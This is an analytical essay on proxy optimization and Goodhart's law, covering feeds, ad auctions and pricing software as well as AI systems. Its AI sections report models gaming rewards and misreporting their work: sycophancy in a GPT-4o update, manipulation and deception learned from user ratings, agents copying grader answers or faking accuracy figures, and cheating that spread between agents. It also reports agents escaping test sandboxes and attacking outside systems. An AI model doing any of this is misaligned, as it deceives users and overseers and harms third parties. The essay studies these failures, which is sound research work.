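Among deployed systems, chatbots and AI agents come closest to advanced AI. A feed picks from existing posts and a pricing program picks a number, but a language model can write any text. An agent is a language model that can also run programs, edit files and browse the web, and it may take a long series of these actions to finish one task. It therefore has far more ways to raise a score than a feed or a pricing program does, including ways the score's designers never considered.

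### How ratings and tests become rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they give the model a prompt, let it write responses, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

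Some training signals come from people, such as paid raters who compare answers and users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Their approval is a proxy for how much the answer helped. For programming and similar tasks, developers can use an automatic grader that runs the model's code against a set of tests. The goal is then a program that works, and the proxy is the share of tests it passes. Tests check only the cases somebody wrote down, so a program that returns the right answers only for those cases gets full marks.

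Changing the weights of these signals can change which option scores highest, as with Facebook's ranking formula. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and two possible replies get these invented scores.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Predicted user rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with 20% weight on the user rating | 0.64 | 0.58 |
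| Total with 40% weight on the user rating | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once the user rating has more than about 29% of the weight, and training then starts to push the model towards flattery. This threshold differs from prompt to prompt, so the change would be more gradual over many prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

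The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

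OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

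The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI judged the new model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were now part of the reward, and by side-by-side preferences and usage. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, that would have looked like an improvement in the test. OpenAI had no separate measure of the goal, whether that means users' real interests or the company's published standards for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

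OpenAI took about five days to release and withdraw the update, whereas Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Flattery is easy to spot in a single conversation, but a slower or subtler change in how a chatbot influences people could last much longer.

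OpenAI restored the old version, in effect judging that the update had left users worse off, which is the most serious of the three claims people make under Goodhart's law. It has not published the rate of sycophancy before or after the change, or the weights of its reward signals. Outsiders therefore know the direction of the effect but not its size, and they cannot tell whether a smaller weight on user feedback would have been harmless.

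*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give a later version of ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on some of ChatGPT's answers, and they picked up the habit too. The harm was trivial, but the case shows how an error in a proxy can carry over from one model to the next.

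### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when user ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The model learned a different way to please users in each of four settings:

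- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- Booking: the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
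- Politics: the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as the ratings rose. This is close to dose-response evidence, since the researchers measured the model's behaviour separately from the ratings at many stages of training. The experiment shows that even a simple training method quickly produces whatever replies earn approval. But because the researchers designed the users to reward harmful replies, it does not show how often real people approve of things that harm them.

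Williams and colleagues partly addressed this objection by making only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful replies. The model also saw background information hinting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If it gave harmful replies to all of those users, the overall rate would still be only 2%, so a company monitoring the average could easily overlook the harm.

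The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

#### Competing for an audience

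In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for customers, votes and attention. Two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from Meta's Llama series, wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In one of the two training methods, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for false or harmful content.

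According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. For social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These figures make the trade-off look worse than it was. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model, while the harms are relative increases, most of them from low starting rates. The sales and election comparisons also combine results from different models or training methods. The table below matches each gain with the harm measured in the same model, trained with the method that included the audience's comments. "False claims" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in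 the other two.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

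False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but these claims were too rare to explain most of the gains. Even if every misleading sales pitch from Llama had won its contest, those pitches would have added only about 1.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag as misleading. The extra dishonesty looks more like a side effect of learning to write persuasively than the main reason for success. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often without winning noticeably more contests.

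El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gains in sales were not limited to the simulated audience. Sellers would benefit from this training, but some buyers would be misled. The experiment can't show how the harm grows with the strength of training, because it has only three versions of each model, the original and one for each training method.

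### Cheating on tasks

Researchers who test agents use "reward hacking" or "cheating" whenever an agent passes a check by a method that the task did not allow, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The goal here is that of whoever set the task, who wants it done properly.

Early measurements came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In June 2025 it published the rates at which a model cheated under different instructions, which Rogero reproduces:

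| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The figures are all multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and the differences between prompts may be due to chance. But none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

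Stricter instructions helped more in a larger study from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The proxy and the goal are on the same scale here, and they differ by 15.4 percentage points. This gap is a slight overestimate of how much cheating inflated the models' apparent ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to find it honestly.

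Listing forbidden actions in the prompt and threatening automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching for published answers to probing the test system. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each was run only once per task and prompt, so the increases Kouremetis found may be random variation.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines what makes cheating attractive to agents. Its tasks are realistic and can be completed honestly, but they also offer shortcuts. In one task, an agent has to find certain records in a large log file. One model noticed the grader's folder and copied the answers from it, which took two steps instead of about eight. In another task, an agent had to submit a trained model. It saw that the checker never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

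Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding any new shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and all 13 models cheated more. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cheating also increased with the number of tasks in a sequence. It was rare with one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself, which probably explains the jump.

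This is one of the few results in which researchers varied something over many levels, though they varied the length of the work rather than the strength of optimization. It fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the gap between results on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the programming task. Closing the loopholes with stricter checks and less access to the grader's files cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

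#### When training rewards cheating

A model that cheats successfully during training earns a reward and becomes more likely to cheat again, whereas it learns nothing from cheating during an evaluation. Anthropic examined the consequences of rewarding cheating in a November 2025 study that used programming tasks from its production training. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked.

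According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat made other bad behaviour much more common, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers supplied the information about cheating, so the study is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often models learn to cheat on their own.

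Anthropic got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that a model that cheated was following instructions. The model could still exploit the tasks, but the wider bad behaviour became less common. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

### What the differences between models show

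The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

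| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

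GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, and it cheated least, so high capability does not have to bring frequent cheating, at least on tests of this kind. This does not show that capability reduces cheating, because some developers may also train their models more carefully than others. Suppose two developers each have an older model and a newer, more capable one. The first developer's models cheat in 30% and 40% of runs. The second developer's models are both more capable than the first's, but they cheat in only 2% and 5% of runs because they were trained more carefully. Cheating then rises with capability within each company, even though across all four models it falls overall as capability rises.

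Real developers use different reward signals, close different loopholes and put different amounts of work into discouraging cheating. Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences, but not all. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic presumably changed both the model's ability and its training. OpenAI's models have varied even more. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks. Five months later, OpenAI released the two GPT-6.2 models in the table. The tests were different, but a reversal this large suggests that OpenAI changed how it trains its models.

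Other studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two that found they do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it tested on hacking tasks cheated some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The institute concludes that training methods strongly influence the rate. The exceptions in the two studies Rogero lists are consistent with this, since each is a whole family of models from a single developer.

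Thaman's study includes a more controlled comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same design and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The number of tests seems too small to support the paper's most precise percentages, but the difference between the two models is much larger than the margin of error. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the rest of the models' later training also differed.

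Research on a single model during training avoids that problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied what o3 did when a user's instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. According to Rogero, o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. This comes closer to measuring optimization strength than any comparison between finished models.

To separate the effects of capability from those of training, a developer would have to train models of several sizes in exactly the same way and test them on the same tasks, as Pan and colleagues did with much simpler agents. It could also save copies of one model at regular points during training and measure the test scores and cheating of each copy. Gray Swan's tracker was designed instead to inform customers about how the models they can buy behave.

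For those customers, even a low rate of cheating can add up over many tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate held in ordinary work and each task were independent, an agent that completed 100 tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Cheating may also be hard to find afterwards. When AISI asked models about their own runs, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

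### Cheating that reached real systems

In the rates above, a copied answer and a cyberattack each count as one cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system to pass messages for over two months before that, and training continued throughout. When the system crashed, OpenAI discovered this and closed the loopholes, but within days the agents had found another way to use the same system.

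In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and by early September it had added a fourth. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The proxy in these cases was success at the assigned test, and the people whose systems were broken into had no part in the test.

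Government testers have had similar experiences. A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In a separate article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions online during a UK evaluation.

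The messages between OpenAI's agents raise the question of whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with six leading models in 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

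A teammate's cheat still influenced agents after an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of them cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no example. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model may therefore cheat far more often in a team than it does alone.

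## Whether the cases fit one scaling curve

The cases do not fit one scaling curve, and most could not have revealed a curve of any shape. The table compares the main cases with the five requirements for showing how failure scales with optimization strength.

| Case | Proxy | Measure of the goal | Measure of strength | Levels | Causal design | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with reward models | Small reward model's score | Large reward model's score | KL divergence | Many | Controlled experiment | Goal rises, then falls |
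| Agents in simulated tasks | Flawed reward | True reward | Mainly model size | Several | Controlled experiment | Goal falls under five of nine proxies, four times suddenly |
| Chatbot trained on simulated users | Users' ratings | Harmful replies | Rounds of training | Many | Controlled experiment | Harm grows with training |
| Coding agents | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | None (program length varied) | Many | Comparison of different tasks | Gap grows with program length |
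| Twitter's feed | Predicted engagement | Tweets users say they want | None | 2 | Each user rated both feeds | Slight gain overall, loss on political tweets |
| Facebook's MSI ranking | Weighted interactions | Daily users, surveys | Weights | 2 published | Company tests, before and after | Early gain in daily users, then a stall |
| Click predictions for ads | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks | Share of ads selected | 2 | Selection from logged data | Overestimate at both levels, no clear trend |
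| Pandora's ads | Ads heard | Listening time | Ads per hour | 9 | Random assignment | Listening falls in a straight line |
| German petrol stations | Stations' profit | Margins drivers pay | Share of local stations with software | 3 | Comparison over time | No change, then a jump |
| GPT-4o update | User ratings and other rewards | None | None published | 2 | Launch and withdrawal | Worse, by an unknown amount |

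Only four cases compare several levels of optimization strength in a controlled or randomized design, and their results have different shapes. Best-of-n produced a hump, the simulated agents had sudden falls under some proxies, the simulated users had steadily growing harm, and Pandora's results followed a straight line. Of these, only Pandora's experiment had real users, and its ad load is only a loose measure of optimization strength.

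These results might still lie on one curve. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and Pandora's nine ad loads may have been too close together to show a bend. Checking this would require a common scale for Pandora's ads per hour and the reward models' nats.

### No common unit of strength

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence, the obvious candidate for that axis, cannot be used to compare even two methods on the same task. In best-of-n, doubling the number of draws adds about 0.7 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

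The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization strength by the proxy score, but reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in that score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. This measure also works only if both methods raise the same score, and a feed and a radio service do not.

The measures available for deployed systems are even harder to convert to nats. An auction that grows from 10 bidders to 100 adds about 2.2 nats of selection, if the ads are interchangeable beforehand. A radio service that goes from three ads an hour to four is not choosing from a larger set of options, so the change has no natural value in nats. When the second of two petrol stations installs pricing software, the number of sellers using it doubles, but the software at the first station is no stronger than before.

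Even in a common unit, the cases would not necessarily fit one curve, because the curve's shape also depends on how good the proxy is. The same amount of selection yields more real improvement with an accurate proxy than with a noisy one. The reward models produced a different curve for each model size and amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Pooling the deployed cases would therefore require measuring the quality of each proxy before optimization began. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated something similar for Google's short-term metrics, but nobody has done so for Facebook's MSI or for the user ratings used to train GPT-4o.

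### The goal is measured by another proxy

The vertical axis has a similar problem. An ad's actual clicks and a program's score on hidden tests are at least on the same scale as the proxy. In most other cases, researchers measure the goal with a second proxy, such as survey answers, the number of people who keep using a service, or another model's score.

The measure chosen to stand in for the true goal can decide whether a case counts as a failure. In *Ranking by Engagement*, the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes two kinds of content that engagement ranking tends to promote. Clickbait, spam and scams draw clicks but drive people away, so platforms can keep more users by demoting this content. Hate speech, nudity and partisan speech often draw clicks and also bring people back. When platforms asked users directly, many were fairly positive about material that the platforms considered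 sensitive. A stronger ranking that promoted more partisan speech could therefore look like a success on retention, a modest success in a survey, and a failure to anyone whose goal was a calmer public debate.

Measuring a stand-in for the true goal can also hide the point where the true goal peaks. Suppose people return to a feed partly because it benefits them and partly out of habit. As the ranking gets stronger over three levels, the benefit goes from 1.0 to 1.5 and back to 1.0, while the contribution from habit goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1.5. Retention, the sum of the two, rises from 1.0 to 2.0 to 2.5. A study that used retention to measure benefit would show steady improvement, even though users lost a third of the benefit between the last two levels.

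Researchers can sometimes check one measure against another. Milli and colleagues asked both readers and GPT-4 about each tweet's content, and the results were in the same direction, which makes their findings on anger and partisanship more reliable. This check doesn't work for the goal, because only the user can say whether a tweet was worth seeing, and users' survey answers may differ from how they feel after an hour of scrolling.

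Laboratory curves have this weakness too, even when people supply the labels instead of a large model, because raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier human-feedback experiment in which a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and a curve based on those raters' approval would have kept rising.

### Two curves that agree until it matters

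Companies usually change course once they notice harm, so there is no data on what would have happened if they had optimized the same proxy two or three times as hard. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, Google cut its mobile ad load, and Zillow closed its home-buying business. When the optimization stops also depends on who is losing. Zillow bore its own losses and quit, but drivers who pay more for petrol cannot switch off a station's pricing software.

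Data from the near range can fit very different futures. Take two formulas for the goal at strength d:

Hump: d(1 − 0.1d)

Plateau: 4.05(1 − (7/9)^d)

The hump has the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. The plateau keeps rising, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling of 4.05.

| Strength d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hump | 0 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 0 |
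| Plateau | 0 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.14 | 2.57 | 2.90 | 3.72 |

A company that had tested only strengths 0, 1 and 2 would find that both formulas fit perfectly. Testing more users at those strengths would not show which formula is right, because the two curves are identical there. At strength 10, one formula predicts no remaining benefit, while the other predicts more than twice the benefit measured at strength 2.

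Another measurement helps distinguish the curves only if it is taken at a high enough strength. At strength 3 the curves differ by 0.04, which is too little to detect with a standard error of 0.05. At strength 4 they differ by 0.17, more than three standard errors. If strength d is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the laboratory formulas, best-of-n needs about 150 draws to reach strength 2 and 22,000 to reach strength 3. It would need about 200 billion to reach strength 5, where the hump peaks.

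Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the far end of a curve, which is rare in this field. But their forecast extended the range of d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, and was based on measurements at many levels. In most deployed cases, predicting the effect of much stronger optimization would require extrapolating further from far fewer points. Even Pandora's data, which cover nine ad loads, fit several formulas whose predictions for higher loads differ widely.

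### Which cases become public

A larger collection of cases would not necessarily make up for the weakness of each one, because the existing collections consist of failures. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems, is built from reports, usually news articles, that anyone can submit. Editors decide whether each report qualifies and group it with others about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a list of AI systems that met the letter of their objective but missed its purpose.

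Such lists are useful for learning how proxies fail. They cannot give a failure rate, because they leave out the systems that worked, and few entries describe how strongly a system was optimized. Suppose a list contained ten failures of weakly optimized systems and ten of strongly optimized ones. If companies were running 1,000 weakly optimized systems and 100 strongly optimized ones, the failure rates would be 1% and 10%. If they were running 1,000 of each, both rates would be 1%, but the list would be the same. Reliance on the press also biases the lists towards failures that make a good story, such as a book about flies priced at $23 million. An ad system that overpredicts clicks by 3% is unlikely to appear.

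Companies record the missing successes but publish very few of them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that each platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. The published experiments are therefore a tiny, non-random sample.

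The workshop discussed how often a change improves a short-run proxy in a test but harms the long-run goal, or the reverse. Participants largely agreed that these reversals are rare, and that they are overrepresented in publications because they are more interesting. For example, if 100 of 10,000 experiments show a reversal, and companies publish one in ten of those but only one in a thousand of the rest, about half of the published experiments will show a reversal, compared with 1% of all experiments.

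Some evidence supports the participants' view. Netflix researchers examined 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, two weeks of data would lead to the same launch decision as two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could find no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. However, two months is too short to detect the slowest losses. Pandora's listeners, for example, took more than a year to adjust. A platform that ran 10,000 tests a year with 95% agreement would also still make 500 decisions that two months of data would have changed, though many would involve small effects.

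The reversals that participants recognized were mostly in a few areas, including changes to content quality, heavy monetization of games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook weakened the quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Both tests used random assignment, and in both the effect on the goal emerged later than the effect on the proxy. As described, each test compared a single change with no change,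 so they show that the proxy had the wrong sign but not where the sign changes as the ranking gets stronger.

Selection can also hide failures. A company has little reason to publish an experiment in which its product harmed people, and most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from a leak. Pandora's agreement with its researchers kept the full costs and benefits private. Many of the workshop's participants worked for platforms that depend on short tests, so they have experience that outsiders lack, but perhaps also some reason to trust the method. Published cases probably exaggerate how often proxies fail, but some of the worst failures may be secret, and we can't tell which effect is larger without a list of all the experiments.

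### A study that could find the shape

A better study would start by varying something that is plainly optimization strength, such as the number of candidate posts a feed's ranking scores for each place it fills. With 1, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 candidates, the first step adds 1.4 nats and each later step adds between 1.0 and 1.2, so the levels are spread fairly evenly. At least one level should be stronger than anything the platform normally uses, because humped curves and plateaus differ in that range. The platform could limit the risk by testing that level on a small group and deciding in advance which results would end the test.

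Prediction accuracy should vary separately from the number of posts searched. People would ordinarily say that increasing either makes the system stronger, but the two may have opposite effects on the gap.

To capture how publishers adapt, the study would need to assign whole countries or language communities to different levels, as well as individual users. Estimates from these groups would be less precise because there are far fewer groups than users. The study should last at least a year, since retention responds slowly.

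As for what to record, researchers would want the following at every level:

- the proxy score of each post the system showed and of those it passed over, from which they could calculate the strength of selection
- at least two measures of the goal that play no part in the ranking, such as a weekly survey and the payment people would accept to give up the service
- results for small groups as well as averages
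- what publishers posted, and how it changed

Platforms have enough users for this experiment. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.02 standard deviations between two levels, or about 235,000 people for six levels. That is far more than Stray and colleagues could recruit, but a tiny share of a large platform's users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms already run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, though few have a large collection of long experiments. Publishing the plan beforehand and the result at every level afterwards would deal with the selection problem for that study.

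### What EU law lets researchers request

Outsiders cannot run such an experiment on Facebook or YouTube, but European law now lets them request some of the data from experiments that companies have already run. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide data to "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 2025, sets out the procedure. Its examples of data that researchers can request include A/B test results, data used to personalize recommendations, records of what individual users saw and did, advertising prices such as cost per click, and logs of changes to moderation systems.

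A researcher applies through a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, then has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain its refusal, though it can extend the deadline. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company cannot automatically refuse on commercial grounds, but its commercial concerns can lead to tighter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyze the data inside a secure system.

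The law covers existing data, and a company can object that the requested data does not exist. Researchers could therefore ask Facebook for the results of its tests of "various strengths" of the MSI scale, if it kept them and they bear on a risk in the EU. They could not use Article 40 to make Facebook run the six-level experiment.

Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and may struggle to justify a request for data on an experiment they have never heard of. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't listed. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, in which the catalogues came across as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

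The requirement to study systemic risk favours some goals over others. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the risks, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The effects of a feed on users or public debate fit this list well. A study of whether ad auctions overpredict clicks would be harder to justify, because overprediction mainly hurts advertisers and the platform itself. Pricing software used by petrol stations and landlords falls outside these rules.

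So far the procedure has produced little data. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). According to Bruns, regulators had not approved any by mid-September. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request and advise later applicants.

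The law may also give researchers access to some evidence on chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has four months to meet the additional duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Researchers could then try to obtain the A/B tests behind an update like the one to GPT-4o, including any that compared different weights on user feedback. It is not yet clear how much of a chatbot's training and testing regulators will treat as part of a search engine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

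## Where extrapolation to advanced AI holds and where it fails

The failures of feeds, auctions and chatbots matter more if they help predict the behaviour of advanced AI, meaning systems that plan over long periods, act widely in the world and outperform people at most tasks. Researchers have argued about whether they do since at least 2019, and much of the argument concerns recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user.

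### The dispute over recommender systems

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon made an early case for learning from recommenders, arguing that these systems share several technical problems with advanced AI. Both have to learn what people want from limited feedback of uneven quality, and to keep working under attack. Recommenders have billions of users, so researchers could test an idea quickly and drop it if it failed. They also face attackers that no company could imitate internally, such as intelligence agencies trying to influence elections.

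Vendrov and Nixon guessed that making recommenders serve their users well would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem of making advanced AI do the same, though they could also imagine 0.1% or 90%. They also saw a risk in success, because methods that work on recommenders might stop working above some level of capability, and by then people might have learned to trust AI.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Vendrov and Nixon about both the harm recommenders cause and their similarity to advanced AI. Vendrov and Nixon had opened by blaming recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah pointed out in a comment that two of their four sources were news articles, another was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones. In a separate post, he argued that the core difficulty with advanced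 AI is that it acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations. Recommenders do neither, so he expected work on them to teach little about that difficulty.

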